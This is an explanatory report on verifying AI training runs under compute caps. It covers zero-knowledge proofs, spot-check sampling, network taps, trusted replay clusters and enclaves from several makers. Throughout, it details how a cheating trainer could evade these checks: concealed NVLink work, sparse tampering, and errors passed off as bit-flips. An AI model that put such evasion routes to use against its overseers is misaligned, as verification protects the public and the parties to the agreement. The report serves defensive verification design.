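Proving every entry of one matrix product in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would require about 5 × 10¹³ equations, which would take about 14 hours on 1,024 GPUs at the assumed proving speed. Freivalds' test, which GOAT uses to check products quickly, doesn't work here because it adds the numbers in a different order from the GPU, so rounding can make a correct result fail the test. The auditor therefore checks a random sample of entries, which takes about 7 seconds for 4,605 entries.

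### What 4,605 entries can catch

By the spot-check formula, if the trainer has falsified 1% of the entries in an array, 4,605 random checks miss all of them with probability

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Smaller deviations are much easier to miss:

| Share of entries falsified | Chance that 4,605 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 10⁻²⁰ chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10⁻²⁰ | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 46,000 |
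| 0.01% | 63% | about 460,000 |

The 1% threshold is based on cost, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge they have not established how small a harmful deviation can be. As with steps, a value doesn't count as an error if the GPU calculated it correctly from a false value.

The auditor also has to pick a bad step to check. If 1% of steps are bad, a check of 1,000 sampled steps misses every bad one with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If only one step in 100,000 is bad, the same check misses it 99% of the time. The 10⁻²⁰ figure applies only to an array that the auditor has chosen to check.

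### The opening proof and the compute cap

After the trainer publishes the first commitment, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full step on them from the starting weights and proves the result, so the commitment has to describe a program, data and weights that work together.

This opening proof doesn't show where the starting weights came from. A trainer could spend most of its computation on an undeclared run, then declare the resulting weights as the starting point of a smaller run. The auditor could require starting weights generated from a public random seed, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a full method for checking the weights' origin to future work.

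Each later proof can also enforce a limit on total computation. The zkVM keeps a running count F, and accepts step t only if

F(t) = F(t − 1) + computation in step t, and F(t) ≤ cap

For example, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Split evenly over 100,000 steps, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations per step. If the cap were 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk, the trainer could not produce a valid proof for step 26,316 or any later step.

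A trainer could try to evade the compute cap by running extra steps, but the traffic record would show more exchanges between machines than the declared steps require. The trainer could also use undeclared data. If it secretly doubled the data, about half the steps would contain examples missing from the committed dataset, and checking the inputs of seven random steps would catch this with probability 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

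Those input checks work only if the trainer commits to the data it used. If it commits to declared examples while training on others, the false value will be elsewhere in the step, where seven input checks won't find it. Catching it then depends on the traffic record and on checks of the arithmetic. The cap also doesn't cover machines without taps.

### Is 2 to 10% realistic?

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million training budget, the estimates are:

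| Item | Share of the training budget |
| --- | --- |
| Making GPU results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% |
| Proving sampled work | 0.33% |
| Total | about 2–10% |

Making training repeatable slowed Llama 7B on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Almost all of the slowdown came from attention's backward pass. *ReplayAudit*'s exact recording caused a much larger slowdown, 49.9% with 2,048-token texts. Part of the difference may be because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose repeatable versions of individual operations instead of turning on PyTorch's general deterministic mode.

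Other evidence supports a low figure for the overhead of repeatability. CertiSum reported about 2% on an unchanged setup. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training and running a model with fully repeatable software at "minimal performance overhead".

However, the Llama 7B test didn't include tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix product across the GPUs in a server. NVIDIA's communication library can make the resulting sums repeatable, but only with at least 64% less bandwidth on large messages. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this could add 6 to 10% to the time each step takes, although they expect less if the GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. They propose writing a faster routine for repeatable sums.

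The storage estimate is 81 TB, enough for the weights from 100 steps at 810 GB each. That is small for a cluster of this size, but it covers only 16-bit weights. Checking the optimizer's updates requires full checkpoints, which would take about 486 TB for 100 steps at 12 bytes per parameter.

The auditor must also issue challenges before the trainer deletes the records, or the trainer must be able to recreate them from older checkpoints. One option is to divide the run into short windows, each with its own secret seed, and finish checking each window before the trainer deletes that window's records. The blueprint's security analysis doesn't yet cover this version.

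The proving estimate seems the most optimistic. Proving a full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The 0.33% budget pays for:

- 10,000 checks of a single operation
- 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass
- 100 checks of six layers in a row
- 10 full steps.

This is much less coverage than checking 1,000 full steps, which would cost about $14 million. Suppose 1% of steps are bad, and the trainer confines the false values to one matrix product in each, such as one that computes a gradient near the top of the model. A step has roughly 2,600 matrix products, so an auditor who chose checks uniformly at random within the 0.33% budget would catch this trainer only about 17% of the time.

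The estimate for a full step also assumes only 2,048 tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would cover about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 156 million in each of 100,000 steps. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the step's batch, so proving even one entry would take vastly more work than the estimate allows. The auditor could check a random part of the batch instead, but would be more likely to miss tampering.

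### Has anyone proved backpropagation before?

In summarising their open problems, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. Taken literally, this is wrong. At least three earlier systems have done it:

| System | Largest model | Weights that training changes | Proving time per step |
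| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | all | under 1 second |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | all | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | small add-on matrices | about 2–4 minutes |

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved training steps for an eight-layer image network with 64 images per batch. The network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is awkward to express in equations. zkDL commits to the sign and size of each number, then uses the same sign to check both the forward and backward passes. Once the trainer has committed to the values on both sides of every ReLU, the proofs for different layers and steps no longer have to follow the order of training, so the prover can combine them to make the proofs smaller and faster to produce.

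Kaizen, the system in Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues' *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), takes longer per step because each new proof also covers all the earlier steps. In a test on VGG-11, another image network, with batches of 16, the proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first published VeriLoRA under the name zkLoRA. It proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update when training language models, although only the LoRA matrices change.

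Elsewhere in the paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. This narrower claim fits the evidence. zkDL and Kaizen prove training for image networks, and VeriLoRA leaves most of the weights unchanged. All three also rely on converting values to integers or fixed-point numbers, and Xia and colleagues found the same conversion in the provers they measured. Akgül and colleagues' fine-tuning proofs also cover only small add-ons and allow for rounding tolerances.

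The difference matters because the proof has to match commitments from the actual run. BF16 stores 1.001 as 1, while a fixed-point system with 16 binary digits after the point stores it as about 1.001. Even with a valid proof, the fixed-point calculation could produce different weights than the GPU did, and therefore different hashes.

The earlier systems have one advantage over the blueprint, because they prove all the arithmetic in a step instead of a sample of entries. The blueprint's next major test is a proof for a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with at least a million parameters and gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

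### Traffic that never reaches the tap

The tap records traffic between servers but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs within a server. With tensor parallelism, much of the communication needed to compute each layer stays inside the server, and the auditor has only the trainer's own hashes for it. A trainer could also do undeclared work inside a server without sending anything over a tapped cable. The tap would miss more on systems like NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs by NVLink.

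Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that an enclave on the GPU could hash this traffic. NVIDIA's current confidential mode lacks both the interface and the speed to do this, and the auditor would have to trust NVIDIA's hardware again. This seems the most serious gap for a compute cap, because undeclared work can run where the auditor has no independent record.

Even for traffic that reaches the tap, the auditor needs to know which part of a message corresponds to which entry of an array. The layout can change with the settings of NVIDIA's communication library, and some messages contain partial sums. The trainer would need a version of the library with a fixed, documented layout.

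### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

The blueprint covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses roughly 32 billion per token. The choice of experts depends on the data, so the pattern of messages changes from step to step.

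For such a model to be checked, the trainer would have to commit to every choice of experts, prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores, and use a fixed rule for ties. These additions look difficult but feasible. Without them, the blueprint doesn't apply to models like Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data, so committing to a fixed dataset isn't enough. The trainer would also have to commit to the random seeds and prove that the declared model generated the answers and the declared rule scored them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with maths and coding tasks, which a fixed program can score. A cap that covered only pretraining would miss all the computation used for reinforcement learning.

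Model outputs have become easier to reproduce. They can vary slightly depending on which other requests share the batch, but *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed this effect by fixing the few batch-dependent values that determine how the software selects its GPU routines. The trainer reproduced the probabilities from the generation stage bit for bit, and generation took only 3% longer per token. Training also remained stable in a test where the standard setup collapsed, so developers may want this repeatability for reasons other than attestation.

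### When honest hardware makes a mistake

GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 to 1,000 times in a run of 10 million GPU-hours.

The auditor would rarely pick the exact number that changed. But when the trainer reruns the step correctly, the values after the error will differ from the committed ones, so the trainer may be unable to answer a challenge about any of them. If 1,000 errors affected 1% of the steps in a 100,000-step run, up to about 100 of the 10,000 single-operation checks could fail even though the trainer was honest. Excusing these failures would let a dishonest trainer pass off tampering as errors, and nobody yet has a reliable way to distinguish the two.

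### The 36-month estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months (by mid-2029), compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Their estimate depends on a faster repeatable method for computing attention's backward pass, a fixed layout for network messages, and the proof of backpropagation.

Wang is continuing the theoretical work with a grant of about $8,000 a month, which would last 4 to 12 months. The first goal is to prove limits on pretraining compute, according to Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026). The most likely failure, according to the page, is that every protocol Wang finds will either cost too much or be insecure.

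## Cross-checking hardware from rival suppliers

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training, and each wants to check the other. China has little reason to trust an enclave from an American company, because the US government could pressure the company into certifying a false signing key. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese enclave. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on hardware makers from one country.

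### Shavit's trusted cluster

In an early proposal by Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, every AI chip would save the part of the model held in its memory at random times, about once every ten days, and log a hash of it. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the trainer would have to account for each logged hash with a training transcript.

To check a transcript without revealing it, the two sides would use a cluster that both trust, with no network connection or permanent storage:

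1. The trainer gives the verifier hashes of its settings, data and checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks segments of the run to check.
3. The trainer loads the originals into the cluster, which compares them with the hashes.
4. The cluster retrains each segment and checks that the result is close enough to what the chip logged.
5. The cluster reports only a pass or a fail.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world with 90% probability, assuming 10 million chips and 1,000 inspections per person each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

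Finding chips for the trusted cluster is difficult. Shavit suggests that a third party or both sides together could run the cluster, but a state that fears a hidden flaw in an enclave would also fear one in these chips.

### Cankaya's taps

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system meant to work without any chip that both sides trust. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya presents it as a current best idea, lists open questions throughout and asks experts to correct it.

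As in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' blueprint, taps hash network traffic, in this case that of a group of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the trainer keeps the traffic or whatever it needs to regenerate it. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the trainer feeds the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre for checking. The verifier can recheck old records with better software, so cheating missed at first could still be caught.

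The trainer doesn't have to trust the verifier's tap, because an optical splitter gives the trainer a copy of everything the tap sends. The splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass. The trainer recomputes the hashes and confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.

Both sides can inspect the glass under a microscope, but chips are much harder to inspect. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

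The design suits running finished models better than training them. By default, the taps monitor the links that carry prompts, answers and files, while gradients travel over much faster internal links that are harder and more expensive to tap. Alternatively, the whole training cluster could be treated as one sealed unit. The taps would then capture the data going in and the model coming out, but not the individual training steps. To let the verifier sample steps, the trainer would also have to send regular checkpoint hashes out through a tap.

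### Three devices in a sealed room

The sealed room holds at least three small computing clusters from different supply chains. The trainer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. A check goes like this:

1. Optical splitters give all three clusters the same data.
2. Each cluster compares the data with the committed hashes and replays the work.
3. The parties compare the three verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless all of them agree.
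4. The trainer's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the message is unchanged.

A false pass can occur only if all three clusters agree on it, so the verifier needs to trust only its own cluster. A majority vote would be weaker, because the trainer and a friendly third party could outvote the verifier.

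Replaying a training step takes fast chips, and a state may not be able to make its own. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a small controller that its owner trusts and a fast replay chip that nobody has to trust. The controller gives the replay chip the inputs but not the trainer's claimed result, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that result. This defence doesn't help if the trainer's GPUs and all the replay chips share a backdoor that alters training in the same way, because every replay would then reproduce the altered result.

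The three clusters also have to reproduce the trainer's rounding. Cankaya proposes that the trainer record the GPU type, software versions, batch size and how it divided the work, so that other chips can imitate the original arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference with a 4-billion-parameter model, but not for training.

### An adversary who fears getting caught

Shavit and Cankaya both assume a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who cheats only if they expect to get away with it. Unlike an open attacker, who can keep trying until something works, a covert adversary fails the first time anyone notices, so the verifier can rely on random checks and several imperfect layers of defence.

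This is a reasonable assumption about a state that wants the agreement to last. It is much less safe if the state believes one secret training run would give it a lasting advantage, because the state may not mind getting caught afterwards. Cankaya also acknowledges that a state could practise its attacks on a copy of the equipment until they work reliably.

According to the draft's sampling table, 1,000 checks without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than 0.3% of the work is false. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. In a run of 100,000 steps, 100 could still be false, which is more than enough to plant a backdoor.

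### When the results don't match

A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these apart the attribution problem. The draft distinguishes three situations:

| What happens | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The trainer's data is missing or doesn't match its hash | The trainer fails the check |
| The data matches, but the replay gives a different result | The parties investigate the trainer's claim and the equipment |
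| The three clusters disagree | Nothing leaves the room, and the parties investigate |

False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing mismatches as malfunctions would let a cheater explain away real violations.

Even reliable equipment would cause some disputes. Suppose each cluster gets one replay in 100,000 wrong, and a daily audit replays 1,000 samples on each of the three. About 3% of audits, or roughly 11 a year, would include an error. Repeating the replay would resolve most of these disputes, but not those caused by the occasional GPU errors in the original run, described earlier.

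Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn what usually causes false alarms. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, ending with a finding of error or malice. These steps may be the hardest part to negotiate because each one could reveal more of the trainer's secrets, and the draft doesn't work them out.

A disagreement can leak information. The verifier's cluster could be rigged to fail whenever a certain bit of the model's weights is 1, which would reveal that bit. Cankaya therefore suggests letting the trainer demand an investigation if faults exceed a set limit.

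### Guards, factories and cost

The system still needs a lot of physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors have to monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors also check random samples of the optical parts and tamper-evident seals.

Under Cankaya's rules, a state trusts a chip only if it made and assembled the chip at home. Few countries could do this with advanced chips. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. The controllers could use older technology, but a country with no suitable factory would have to trust an ally.

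Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance depends on keeping the cost below 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally below 1%. These are targets, and the draft doesn't estimate the cost of the whole system.

For training, the replays alone could use up the smaller budget. Replaying 1% of steps on three clusters takes 3% of the run's computation. If the replay hardware is as efficient as the trainer's and has to keep up with the run, the verifier can check only one step in 300 on a 1% budget, and has nothing left for taps or guards.

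### Signal's three enclaves

Signal, a private messaging app, already uses enclaves from different makers to let people who lose their phones recover their encryption keys with a PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, SVR3, which spreads the information needed for recovery across Intel SGX enclaves on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves on Google's and Nitro enclaves on Amazon's.

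A simple version of secret sharing shows why this helps. To split the secret number 42, you pick two random numbers below 100, such as 17 and 90, and then a third that makes the last two digits of the sum 42. The third number is 35, because 17 + 90 + 35 = 142. Someone who has only two of the numbers learns nothing about the secret.

SVR3 uses a more complex method that also involves the PIN. Each enclave answers a limited number of guesses, then deletes its key. If the limit is ten, an attacker who has broken two of the three enclaves still gets only ten guesses, because the third stops answering. An attacker who breaks all three can guess without limit and easily find a short PIN.

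The system costs $0.0025 per user per year, and recovery takes about 0.4 seconds. When the paper came out, Signal had rolled out part of SVR3 to millions of users and was still deploying the rest.

### Secrets and certificates

A verifier could apply the same rule and accept a training claim only if enclaves from all three makers sign it, so a forger would need to break all three. But certifying a result differs from protecting a secret in important ways.

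The first is the amount of work. Each of Signal's enclaves does a small calculation with its own key, while each training enclave would have to replay the whole step. Dividing the step among the enclaves wouldn't work, because one broken enclave could then corrupt its part, as with the CPU and GPU on a single server.

Replay also makes secrets easier to steal. Each of Signal's enclaves holds information that is useless without the others, but each enclave that replays a training step holds the weights and the data. Suppose each maker's enclave has an independent 5% chance of getting broken. With three makers, the chance that someone can forge a result is

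0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

and the chance that someone can steal the model is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

This is why Cankaya puts so much effort into sealing the room.

Signal can also limit the damage from an old theft. Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker won't break all three enclaves in the time it takes to notice a flaw and replace the affected machines. Someone forging a training claim can take longer. They could steal an Intel key one year and an AMD key two years later, then use both to sign a false claim about an old run, unless the verifier accepts only quotes that the trainer logged publicly at the time of the run.

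Losing one maker's enclaves is less of a problem for training than for Signal, whose users can't recover a key unless all three groups of enclaves are working. A trainer who has kept the transcript can repeat a failed check later on a patched machine.

### Do different brands fail separately?

SVR3 grew out of *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022), which argues that a company renting servers from three clouds still controls all of them, so a thief who steals its passwords gets everything. The paper proposes running the same program in enclaves from different makers, each of which attests to the program and keeps a log of every update. Users can then check that all the enclaves ran the published code. The paper's prototype ran only on Amazon's Nitro.

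Dauterman and colleagues warn that few companies make trusted hardware, so a system with many enclaves will have to reuse some brands. Running the same code everywhere also means one bug affects every brand. They say fixing this would take separately written programs or formal verification.

Hardware from rival suppliers also shares weaknesses. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that two 2025 attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke Intel and AMD enclaves by exploiting a similar weakness. Both companies' memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an attacker could learn about the data by placing a device between the processor and its memory. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the TEE.fail attack also affected hardware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

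Keeping servers in separate buildings may protect against physical attacks more than buying them from different suppliers. Someone attacking SVR3 physically would have to get into the data centres of three cloud companies, but a trainer who keeps Intel and AMD servers in the same room could attack both with much the same skills and equipment.

Chip makers can also share security components. In 2023, Shavit noted that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware. Outsiders can inspect the design, but a flaw they miss could end up in chips from all four companies.

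For rival states, the biggest problem is that Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all American. SVR3's mix protects users well against a thief who breaks one company's hardware, but China would still have to worry about the US government pressuring all five.

### Two enclaves for one training step

None of these designs uses enclaves from two makers to attest the same training step. Cankaya's sealed room comes closest, but its clusters rely on their owners' trust and physical security instead of a maker's signature.

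A two-maker version could reuse the training transcript. After the trainer commits to the run, the verifier picks a step and sends a random number to an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave. Both replay the step and put the same hash in their quotes:

message = H( random number, i, C(θᵢ), C(sᵢ), C(dᵢ), C(θᵢ₊₁), C(sᵢ₊₁) )

Here i is the step's number, and the commitments are those in the transcript. The verifier accepts the step only if both quotes are valid and contain this message. It also needs the expected measurement for each enclave, because Intel and AMD measure programs differently.

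Both enclaves would have to produce results identical to the trainer's. CertiSum got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for one number format, so this seems feasible for at least some training runs. Replaying 1% of steps in both enclaves would add about 2% to the run's computation, though the replay would take much longer on ordinary processors than on GPUs.

Deciding where to put the second enclave is harder. If it is in the trainer's building, the trainer could attack both enclaves, but putting it in someone else's building means a copy of the weights has to leave the trainer's control.
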